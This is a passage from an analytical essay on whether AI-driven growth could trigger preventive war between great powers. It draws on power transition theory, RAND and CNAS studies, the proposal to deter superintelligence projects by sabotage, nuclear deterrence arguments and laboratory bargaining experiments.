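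But growth need not stop at 120%. The dominant state might expect the shift to continue until the challenger had nine times its output and a 90% chance of winning. For each shift, the table shows the longest duration that would still meet the condition and the smallest growth gap that would complete the shift in that time.

| Cost of war to each side | Window alone (56% to 45%) | Shift that ends at 90 to 10 |
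|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5 years, 16 points | 12.8 years, 19 points |
| 4% | 10 months, 48 points | 11.5 years, 21 points |
| 10% | Never | 7.7 years, 31 points |
| 20% | Never | 1.7 years, 146 points |

These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. They suggest that a dominant state would have more reason to fight over where the growth was leading than over being overtaken. If each side lost 20% of the stakes in a war, as it easily could in a nuclear one, the condition would require a growth gap of about 150 percentage points, well beyond what most people mean by explosive growth. If each side lost 23%, no growth gap would be large enough to meet the condition.

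The calculation also assumes that the challenger would concede everything in dispute while it grew. If it offered only 56% of the stakes, matching the dominant state's present chance of winning, then with costs of 2% the condition would hold for any window shorter than about 28 years. A growth gap of 1.5 points would be enough. The size of the challenger's offer can therefore matter more than its growth rate. But if combined costs exceed 10%, the window alone still gives no reason for war.

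The weakest assumption is that winning depends on output. Carroll and Kenkel found that CINC, which measures a state's share of material resources, can be a very poor guide to who wins a dispute. AI could make output an even worse guide, because it might affect weapons and the economy at different times. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the economic benefits of AI but may bring forward the harm, since breaking one link can disable the whole chain. His example is someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system. A state might gain such an ability years before AI made much difference to its GDP, and the balance of power would then shift while measured GDP was still far from parity.

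### Four paths

AI could affect two rivals in at least four ways. Suppose the challenger's output starts at two-thirds of the dominant state's, roughly China's position at market exchange rates.

If AI raises the challenger's growth rate to 10 percentage points above the dominant state's, the challenger enters the parity range after 1.8 years, overtakes the dominant state after 4.1 and leaves the range after 5.9. This is the transition Organski described, at several times the usual speed. The dominant state has less than two years to respond before parity begins.

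**AI speeds up the dominant state's growth.** If the same growth gap favors the dominant state, the challenger's output falls to 40% of the dominant state's after five years and 25% after ten. Parity never arrives, but the challenger's chance of winning, measured by output share, falls from 40% to 29% and then 20%, which gives it a motive for preventive war. With war costs of 2% each and 5% discounting, the gap must be a little over 21 points to meet the condition for war, so a 10-point gap is too small. The threshold is higher than in the first table entry partly because the challenger starts out weaker. It would have to start a war that it would probably lose, as Japan did in 1941.

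**Both accelerate equally.** If AI adds the same number of percentage points to each state's growth rate, the growth gap does not change. Two states that were growing equally fast keep the same relative power, so a challenger with two-thirds of the dominant state's power stays outside the parity range. A challenger already inside the range would stay there indefinitely, and Organski's theory holds that war is more likely at parity. AI might instead multiply both growth rates by the same factor. If it raised 3% and 5% to 15% and 25%, the gap would widen from 2 points to 10, and the parity window would shrink from 20 years to 4.

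**Both follow the same path, but one starts later.** If an adoption lag puts one of two otherwise equal states a year behind the other, its output is always what the leader's was a year before. At 3% growth, the leader is 3% ahead. At 30% growth, it is 35% ahead, which puts the trailing state at 74% of the leader's output and outside the parity range. Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months in 2023–25, and a lag of that length would give the leader a lead of about 19% at 30% growth. The lag in using AI throughout an economy could be much longer or shorter than the lag in building the best model.

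When the leader's growth returns to 3%, a state one year behind closes most of the gap without becoming any better at using AI. This would follow the pattern Organski described for industrialisation, but over years instead of generations. A challenger might drop out of the parity range and return within a decade.

By Copeland's reasoning, the danger would depend on whether the trailing government expected to catch up. That government might not be able to tell from early output figures whether it would, because a temporary gap could look the same as a permanent one.

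### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A short lag could become permanent if growth itself kept accelerating. Davidson makes this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative size stays the same. But if AI lets an economy turn output into more labour, and that labour into still more output, its growth rate may rise with its size. He uses the equation

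Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is starting output and k is a constant, so that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose the dominant state starts at 3% growth and the challenger, with two-thirds of its output, starts at 2%. After 20 years they are growing at 7.5% and 3.3%, and the challenger has 44% of the dominant state's output. After 30 years they are growing at 30% and 5%, and it has 17%. An initial lead that looked modest has become preponderance, without any fighting or any difference in how well the two states use AI.

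In this simple version the countries don't trade. If they do, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of the country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to pull away from the rest.

He thinks the United States might reach that point through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The comparison works only in terms of odds, because eight times the US share of a quarter would exceed total world output. Multiplying odds of 1 to 3 by eight gives 8 to 3, or a share of 73%. The analogy is loose, because Britain started from a very small share and had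 few competitors with factories of their own. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so a bloc is more likely to reach that point than a single country.

Davidson considers the spread of technology the most serious objection. The leader has to make each discovery, while others can copy it, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers built on American training techniques. Foreign developers can also buy access to a company's AI and train their own models on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart.

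American AI companies also have a commercial reason to spread AI. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so these companies would earn more by selling their services abroad. An American AI might show workers at an existing German plant how to build advanced robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany.

To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. Davidson tentatively thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led coalition that extends today's controls on AI chips. He also suggests that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming energy and materials in space before others get there.

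Forethought's essay sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader, but the outcome it describes is the kind of shift that gives a trailing state the strongest motive to fight. Suppose a challenger expected its chance of winning a war to fall from 40% to 10%, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the stakes by fighting. The condition for war would then hold if the shift took less than about 2.7 years. The spread of technology reduces this danger because it limits how far the challenger falls behind. Controls on that spread, which would let a leader outgrow the world, would therefore also give its rival more reason to attack.

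### Adoption and invention

History offers some evidence on whether inventing a technology gives a country a lasting lead. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that inventing a technology first usually matters less than adopting it widely. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which eventually change most of the economy. The reviewers in Drezner, Wei and colleagues' *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025) summarise his cases.

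In the first industrial revolution, British trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. This helped factories and machinery spread across the country. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had outstanding chemists and led the chemical industry, but the United States applied basic chemical processes in many more industries. American firms also spread the use of machine tools, and the United States became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics and seemed likely to overtake the United States. Computers then spread faster and further through the American economy than through Japan's, and the United States had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

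Japan is the most useful case because the usual theory, that leadership goes to the country with the most advanced industries, wrongly predicted that Japan would overtake the United States. Ding also tests his theory on a larger set of countries. He concludes that the United States is better placed than China to gain from AI because it has more people with the right skills spread throughout its economy. China's lead in factory robots is evidence against this, at least for manufacturing.

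Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, finds Ding persuasive about the past but doubts that the theory helps with the future, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, want to know which institutions make a country good at adoption before it succeeds, because one can always find such institutions afterwards. They also think Ding pays too little attention to politics, including governments that deliberately block a technology.

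If adoption matters most, many countries could gain from AI without building the best models. A manufacturer can buy software that catches defects without training a model or owning advanced chips. The Chinese-language article *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports a *Financial Times* survey of 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe, about 54% of whom expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly from AI over the next decade. The gains may still be uneven. International Monetary Fund research cited in the article finds that countries with more capital, better skills and stronger digital infrastructure adopt AI earlier. The United States and China are both well supplied with all three by world standards, so it is more plausible that one will lag modestly behind the other than that only one will grow.

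Ding's cases also suggest that the shift would be slow. Decades can pass between the appearance of a general-purpose technology and its effect on productivity. Drezner observes that a power transition would then begin long before anyone noticed it, too early for most politicians to care. That would be a problem for a government trying to preserve its lead, but it would also weaken the motive for preventive war, since leaders are unlikely to fight over a decline they cannot yet see. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be different because it replaces workers quickly and its self-replication could drive its spread. If so, past adoption lags would be a poor guide, and governments could see the shift coming within a single term of office.

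## Strategic analyses of preventive attack in an AI race

A government that believed a rival's AI was about to transform the balance of power would have to decide whether to accept the change or use force to prevent it. Security scholars began to study this decision closely in 2025. Because there has been no past race to AGI, they apply the theory of preventive war to assumptions about what AGI could do and make comparisons with nuclear history.

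### When an attack would look worthwhile

One of the most systematic studies is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), from RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Burdette and Demelash ask whether a state might fight to keep AGI's advantages for itself or to deny them to a rival. They assume rapid technical progress and study the politics.

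Their analysis depends on four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in full in *Import AI 430*. The table lists them beside the terms of the bargaining models.

| Variable | Counterpart in the bargaining models | What would favour an attack |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | How far the declining state's chance of winning falls, and how soon | A large, fast and lasting shift |
| How well preventive action works | None, because the models assume that war settles the matter for good | A strike that would stop the rival's programme for many years |
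| What preventive action costs | Each side's cost of war | Little damage and little risk of escalation |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | What the rising state will demand once it is strong | An expectation of war or of extortionate demands |

According to Burdette and Demelash, the danger of preventive attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will rapidly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets there first will keep a durable lead. If AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a trailing state can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack. Whether an early lead would last is an open question. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing temporary leads from self-reinforcing ones.

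Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

A government that already has AGI may have stronger reasons to attack than one trying to stop a rival from reaching it. The latter must act on a forecast. The rival may fail, AGI may prove less useful than expected, or the government may be able to copy it within months. A government with AGI knows what the technology can do. It may also have better weapons and defences, which would reduce its losses in an attack and make success more likely, and it can see that its advantage will shrink once the rival catches up. This resembles Copeland's account of major war, in which the strongest state attacks because it expects to decline. If the state with AGI expected its lead to keep growing,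 it would gain by waiting.

American analysts already discuss using force to stay ahead. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the American government might step in to keep China from building AGI. Stokes thinks that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first, the American government should consider military strikes on the data centres involved. He also argues that building AGI would not by itself make either country dominant, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. If so, a rival would have some time to respond after AGI arrived, which would weaken the case for striking beforehand.

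A strike that only delays a rival is worth little. Suppose a state expects its share of the stakes to drop from 60% to 40% in three years, and sabotage could delay the drop by two years. At a discount rate of 5%, the two extra years at the higher share are worth about 1.6% of everything at stake. If the state would lose 20% of the stakes in a war, any risk of escalation above about 8% would outweigh the gain. A state that expected its share to drop to 10% could accept a risk of about 20%. Delay would also be worth far more if the attacker used the time to reach AGI itself.

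No state has ever attacked another to stop or protect an AGI programme, so the judgement that war is unlikely cannot be checked against past cases. The ranking of the two motives is somewhat more reliable than the estimate of overall risk, because some errors, such as a wrong assumption about the cost of war, would shift the estimates for both motives in the same direction. Analysts can use this kind of reasoning to identify which beliefs and capabilities raise or lower the risk of war, but not to determine whether the chance of war is 1% or 10%.

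The working paper is about preventive war, whereas the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, covers preventive military action more broadly. A cyberattack or a single strike might never become a war, so the risk of some preventive action must be higher than the risk of war, possibly much higher.

### What leaders believe about AGI

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that leaders will act on what they expect AGI to do, which may differ a good deal from what it can do. He argues that decision-makers' beliefs matter more for deterrence than the actual rate of progress towards AGI or the consequences of reaching it.

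According to Mueller, AGI enthusiasts expect it to give a state up to four advantages: military and cyber power that others cannot resist, defences that work even against a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. A government that expected a rival to gain all four would fear for its survival, whereas one that expected only faster growth would have a problem it could deal with over several years.

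Mueller points out that fear leads to war only if deterrence also fails, meaning that leaders decide force is a good way to deal with their fears. Hostility between states is common but rarely leads to war, especially since 1945. He sees no clear reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes about AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

China's leaders do not seem to believe this yet. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, reports that by most accounts Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also think that China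 does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans get there first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. Espionage would help China carry out that plan, but a preventive attack would undermine it.

These are outsiders' readings of a secretive government, and they could go out of date quickly. If American officials keep saying that whoever wins the race will dominate the world, Chinese leaders may eventually believe them. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that advisers who persuade leaders that AGI will be immensely powerful may make an attack more likely, but that advisers who say nothing will leave leaders unprepared. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover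 advantage also favoured a more aggressive response.

Mueller advises a leading state with an insecure rival not to oversell AGI's military potential. He concedes that AI companies have more influence over beliefs about that potential than the American government does, and the companies have a commercial reason to make AGI sound as powerful as possible.

### Whether faster progress is safer

Two other contributors to the collection disagree about how the pace of AI development affects risk. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues that the period before AGI arrives is the dangerous one, because governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that the fast pace is dangerous, because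 competitors cut corners on safety and governments have too little time to understand what is happening.

Kreps starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. The dilemma is worst when states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, and AI is particularly hard to judge because much of the progress lies in code and data. Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

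Kreps also expects AGI to help once it exists. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, and to find risks in its own plans. If rivals built separate systems but agreed on how to test them, the systems' forecasts might converge even if the rivals' interests differed. She acknowledges that such systems could repeat shared errors, and that leaders might trust them too much.

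Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, while Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's timetable than to Kreps's.

Brundage's evidence about cutting corners comes from AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that allow them to relax safeguards if a competitor does. External testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months. He expects military competition to have similar effects, with more serious consequences. One possibility is a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other so fast that a conflict escalates before anyone can stop it. Another is an attack by a state that believes its rival is about to neutralise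 its nuclear weapons. He calls this preemptive war, though it is closer to what most scholars call preventive war, since preemption usually means striking first against an attack that seems imminent.

The Cold War supports both Kreps and Brundage. Its most frightening crises came early, as Kreps says. But relations became more stable partly because the American and Soviet governments had time to develop ideas about deterrence, open lines of communication and negotiate limits, as Brundage argues. Neither writer can show what would have happened if nuclear technology had developed twice as fast.

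Much of Kreps's argument depends on transparency, which a fast race may not provide. She assumes that governments can observe signs of progress such as test results and the scale of computing power. A fast race in secret would shorten the uncertain period but make it more confusing. She also admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose an advantage to one that does not.

Better information can also make an attack more likely. In the earlier example of an uncertain shift in power, a government waits if it sees an even chance that its odds of winning will collapse. If it could learn at the start whether the collapse was coming, it would attack in the half of cases where it was, raising the risk of war from zero to 50%.

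The result is different if the rising state can choose whether to cause the shift. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state that knows its rivals are watching does not start a programme they would go to war to stop. Transparency should therefore help most with deliberate projects, such as a secret effort to build military AI, and less with ordinary economic growth, which a government cannot easily halt to reassure a rival.

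### Nuclear weapons and parity

Nuclear weapons make war between great powers far more destructive, but some power transition theorists think parity is still dangerous. Jacek Kugler and the game theorist Frank Zagare argued in 1990 that deterrence is more secure when a satisfied state is ahead. Near parity it becomes fragile, because a dissatisfied challenger willing to take risks may decide that it could gain from a confrontation. This contradicts the usual view of the Cold War, in which each side's ability to destroy the other kept the peace.

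James Fearon, whose 1995 article on war introduced the commitment problem discussed earlier, comes closer to the usual view in his essay for the 2025 collection. He argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Before 1945, a country in its position would have needed a powerful ally. By Fearon's reasoning, even massive AI-driven growth would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

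If he is right, parity in output matters much less than power transition theory holds. A declining nuclear state can expect to remain safe from invasion whether its output is 80%, 50% or 20% of its rival's. In the bargaining models, its chances of winning a war would then fall less and war would remain very destructive, both of which favour peace.

Fearon allows that nuclear powers can fight. He compares war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can outbid a side with a larger economy. Kugler and Zagare also emphasise the willingness to take risks, but they disagree with Fearon about whether a challenger becomes more dangerous as it draws level.

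AGI could undo this situation either by making it possible to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike or by providing a nearly perfect defence. Fearon considers both unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. The rival could add decoys, move its forces at random and isolate its command systems from outside networks.

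Destroying all of a rival's launchers would require each attack to be extremely reliable. If the rival had 100 launchers and each attack had a 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying them all would be about 37%. At 99.9%, it would be about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives. These figures hold only if the attacks succeed or fail independently, whereas a cyberattack that disabled the whole command system could stop every launcher at once. Fearon answers that the effects of such a cyberattack would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

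A perfect defence would be even harder. The rival could build more missiles, use ones that change course unpredictably, or deliver bombs without missiles. Russia, worried about American missile defences, has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a nuclear warhead. Fearon suggests that a state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, as criminals smuggle drugs. He concludes that fear of losing the race to AGI does not justify a reckless arms race or a preventive attack.

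One reply is that an unfounded fear can still start a war. Rendall and colleagues argue that fear of a first strike could lead states to act too hastily in a crisis, even if no rival could carry one out. Fearon accepts that such fears are dangerous once a crisis is under way, but thinks a planned peacetime attack is unlikely because no government could be confident of success. His argument is more persuasive about such an attack than about one by a government that believes its rival has already decided to strike.

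His countermeasures also carry risks. A missile programmed before launch and cut off from later commands is hard to hack, but nobody can recall it. Hidden bombs in a rival's cities could cause a war if the rival found them. Rendall and colleagues warn that weaker states that are losing ground might let AI make nuclear launch decisions, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. AI could therefore leave nuclear deterrence intact and still make accidental war more likely. Fearon concedes part of this, since he expects states to respond to new threats with arms races that bring "dangers and heightened risks".

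Timing is a further difficulty, because a state may know how to protect its weapons but still need years to build new submarines or communications systems. Fearon can reply that attackers face the same delays, since they must still manufacture and test AI-designed weapons and train people to use them. That reply is strong for missile defences and large fleets of drones but weaker for cyberattacks, which need little manufacturing.

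### Deterring AI dominance by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. They argue that no great power will accept a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, and that other states would act to disable the project. Those states would be at the rival's mercy if it kept control of the superintelligence, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control.

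They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States would begin by covertly sabotaging the training of a rival's AI, and could move on to open cyberattacks. According to a passage reproduced in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, some leaders may contemplate physical attacks on data centres if these measures fail. The passage says such attacks are probably unnecessary, but that in dire circumstances states may resort to wider hostilities or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

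The proposal is meant to prevent the shift in power that causes the commitment problem. If every state expects sabotage as soon as it tries to pull far ahead, it should have no reason to try. The proposal relies on the same logic as Debs and Monteiro's model and has the same main requirement, which is that rivals can see what a state is doing.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims about an American attempt to build superintelligence alone:

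1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States succeeds.
2. China will therefore sabotage the project, or threaten to.
3. The United States will back down to avoid a world war.

Each claim depends on those before it. If each were 70% likely given the previous ones, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all three held. If the first two held and the third failed, the American government would press on while China attacked its AI projects.

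The main critics are Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, who published *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) soon after the proposal appeared. Mazarr later restated their objections. They argue that the threat lacks credibility because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking because superintelligence would probably emerge through many small advances. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted might then be able to block their attacks.

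The credibility objection applies more to physical strikes than to sabotage. In the strategy Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, a state needs only to disrupt the most advanced project, not destroy every data centre, and a cyberattack might do that fairly cheaply. But a limited attack may buy only a few months, and if the victim cannot trace it, the victim gets no clear warning about what to stop doing. Deterrence also requires a government to make some threat known in advance, which is difficult because successful sabotage often depends on secrecy.

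The threshold for attack is a more serious problem. A state that attacks too early may start a war over a project that would have failed, and one that waits too long may lose its chance. Because neither side can be sure what would prompt the other to attack, each would watch for signs of an attack as well as signs of progress. The RAND critics feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr also disputes the analogy with the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction was stable because each side could still retaliate after being attacked, so neither could gain by striking first. Under the proposal, each side promises to strike first. Hendrycks could answer that sabotage is far less destructive than nuclear war and that states will be tempted to use it with or without a doctrine. He would be right about the temptation, but that does not show that the outcome would be stable.

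Brundage would also keep the threat of military action, but only as a last resort against a state that broke agreed safety standards. The standards would provide the missing threshold, but states would first have to agree on them and on how to check compliance, and states that trusted one another enough to do so would need the threat less. Brundage places more weight on inspections and on access to advanced chips, which governments could make conditional on compliance.

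### Taiwan as a trigger

A war that starts over something else might also damage AI projects. Mueller notes that if China and the United States fought over Taiwan, either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. Iran set a small precedent in March 2026, when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. Because that war had already begun, the attacks are weak evidence that a state would start one over AI.

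Taiwan matters to the AI race because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those Nvidia designs. A blockade or invasion could slow American AI development without an attack on American territory. It would also hurt China, which wants advanced chips too, and this gives China a reason for restraint. American export controls weaken that reason, because the less China can buy from Taiwan's factories, the less it loses if they stop.

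The incentive for preventive attack also depends on how leaders expect AI to change the military balance. Chinese leaders would have a reason to attack Taiwan sooner if they thought that AI would soon make it much harder to take. If they expected AI to favour China, they would have a reason to wait, and Taiwan's defenders would have the preventive motive instead. Fearon argues that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in a war. But he guesses that AGI would favour defenders overall, because an attacker has to cross open ground or water and expose its forces.

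He includes Taiwan among the disputes in which the danger of nuclear war rises with how much each side cares about the outcome. China might care more about Taiwan than the United States does, and in a crisis that difference could matter more than which country has the larger economy or the better AI. American leaders might care more than they used to if they thought Taiwan's chip factories would determine who reached AGI first.

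AI could also make a crisis over Taiwan harder to manage. Rendall and colleagues argue that rivals will disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. A government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its systems. Both sides could then expect to win, which is the private-information problem from Fearon's 1995 article. Fearon points out that the same uncertainty could make both sides more cautious, since neither would be sure its own forces would work. This caution helps only while leaders recognise how little they know.

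### Protection, reassurance and accommodation

Governments can reduce the incentive for a preventive attack without winning the race. Mueller groups the options under three headings: protecting AI projects so that an attack would achieve little, threatening to retaliate, and offering the rival a future it can accept. These options sometimes conflict. Protecting data centres makes them harder to attack, but leaving them exposed gives the rival some insurance against misuse of the technology. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion while making the rival stronger.

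Resilience has fewer drawbacks. A state can spread its data centres over many sites, keep spare capacity and improve its ability to trace attacks, and little of this threatens anyone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends prioritising resilience over racing to AGI or restricting progress towards it. Mazarr would combine resilience with formal promises not to attack the other side's AI projects, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind.

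His plan relies on AI progressing gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance gives either country overwhelming power. If progress were sudden, a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep when it mattered most. The plan also requires the United States to keep up in AI while persuading China that it has nothing to fear from American success. But China could see investment that the United States considers prudent as a bid for dominance.

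Better terms of trade might reassure a government that expects to be poorer. A government that expects a foreign power to overrun or overthrow it would want evidence that the leader in AI could not attack successfully, or that someone could stop it. Secure nuclear forces provide some of that evidence. An American effort to build a perfect missile defence could make those forces less effective as a deterrent, and so could do more to provoke a preventive attack than a large increase in American output.

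Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that AGI could help countries make binding commitments. If a rising state could use AI to limit how it used its future strength, and its rival could verify this, the commitment problem would become easier to solve. AGI could also help monitor arms control agreements. Nobody has yet built a system that a rival government would trust for either purpose, and the leading state might be able to remove the limits later.

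The political scientist T. V. Paul argues more broadly that power transitions can be peaceful. In his edited book *Accommodating Rising Powers* (2016), he describes accommodation as a process in which both sides adapt. The established power shares status and leadership, often through international institutions, and the rising power accepts enough of the existing order to coexist with it. He thinks nuclear deterrence and economic ties have made accommodation easier than it was before 1945.

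Paul's case fits the historical evidence that Britain accommodated the rise of the United States and that many declining states reduced their commitments without a war, but it fits an AI-driven transition less well. Chip controls are already cutting some of the economic ties his argument relies on, and institutions change slowly. CNAS reports that when the American and Chinese leaders met in May 2026, they told their officials to set up a channel for further talks on AI. Britain and the United States had decades to adjust to each other, while under the fastest growth forecasts a challenger would pass through the whole parity window in less than two years.

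## Experiments, war games and simulations

In a laboratory, researchers can change how strong a player is today or how much the future is worth, and count how often people choose to fight. Historians cannot do the same with real cases, for example by rerunning July 1914 with a slower-growing Russia. RAND has asked people to advise a president on a rival's AGI programme, and a researcher at King's College London has had language models play the leaders of two nuclear states. None of these studies involves a real power transition.

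### Bargaining games with a coming shift in power

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Dustin Tingley turned Fearon's 1995 model into a game that 72 students played for money. In each anonymous pair, a rising player offered a declining player a share of a one-dollar prize. If the declining player accepted, both took their shares and might go on to divide another dollar. If the declining player refused, both paid 20 cents and a computer drew a winner, who took that dollar and every later one. The rising player had a 30% chance of winning the draw in the first round and a 70% chance after that, so the declining player's best time to fight was at the start.

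Half the students played with a 30% chance of each further round and half with a 70% chance. The model implies that the declining player should accept 73 cents in the first round when the chance is 30%, but that when it is 70%, even the whole dollar cannot make up for the player's weak bargaining position afterward.

After some practice, students refused 63% of first-round offers when the future was long and 51% when it was short. Chance could explain a difference of that size, but the gap was wider (61% against 35%) and more reliable for offers of at least 70 cents. The overall rates were almost identical (54% and 55%) in the students' first run through the game, which matters because governments don't get to practise a power transition.

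Theory predicted that every offer would fail when the future was long and that every pair would settle when it was short. Low offers partly explain the many refusals when the future was short, since the rising players offered only 63 cents on average even after practice. Tingley did not vary the size of the power shift, so his result concerns only the weight of the future.

The prospect of future gains can also encourage fighting when neither side is in decline. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) had 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, choose between splitting 100 points evenly and fighting over them. Each player spent 30 points on arms either way. A fight destroyed another 30 points, but the winner took what was left, received the full 100 points in any later round and never had to arm again.

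Students chose to fight 27% of the time when the game was certain to end after one round, 63% when there was a 50% chance of each further round, and 66% when the chance was 75%. Either player could start a fight alone, so the share of pairs that settled fell from 51% to 13% and then 8%. The students were fighting for a permanent victory, not out of fear of decline, so the game roughly models an AI race in which both governments believe that the winner will keep its lead.

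### Stronger today, weaker tomorrow

The most direct test of preventive war is *Preventive Wars* by Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), who recruited 230 students in Nanjing for the three main versions of a two-stage game. In each stage, the rising player offered the declining player a share of 10 tokens. If the declining player fought instead, the winner took all 20 tokens from the two stages, and each side paid 5 tokens.

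In the baseline version, the declining player had an 80% chance of winning in the first stage and 30% in the second. Fighting at once was worth 11 tokens on average (80% of 20, less 5). The rising player could offer at most 10 in the first stage and had no reason to offer anything in the second. In another version, the declining player's initial chance was 70%, which made fighting worth 9 tokens and a settlement possible. In the last version, the odds matched the baseline, but the rising player could make a binding promise about the second stage.

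| Version of the game | Prediction | Declining players who fought in the first stage | Same, after an offer of all 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning falls from 80% to 30% | War | 57% | 47% |
| Chance of winning falls from 70% to 30% | Peace | 41% | 25% |
| Falls from 80% to 30%, with binding promises | Peace | 44% | – |

Abbink and colleagues conclude that a larger power shift causes more preventive wars. Their results fit that conclusion, but their design changes both the declining player's initial chance of winning and how far it falls. In their model, whether a settlement is possible depends on that initial chance and the cost of fighting. The prediction would be the same if the chance of winning in the second stage were 10% instead of 30%. A cleaner test would hold the initial chance constant and vary how far it falls.

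The evidence about promises is better. When rising players could only announce what they planned to offer later, the announcements had no detectable effect on whether declining players fought. When the promises were binding, fighting fell by about 12 percentage points. The commitment problem implies such a drop, but binding promises prevented only about a fifth of the fights. One reason is that rising players often promised too little. Their combined offers fell short of 11 tokens in 42% of cases. Declining players fought 60% of the time when the offer was too low and 32% of the time when it was sufficient.

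Binding commitments would therefore help only if the rising state used them to make a good enough offer. The same limit applies to the hope that AGI could make arms control agreements verifiable, because verification cannot improve their terms.

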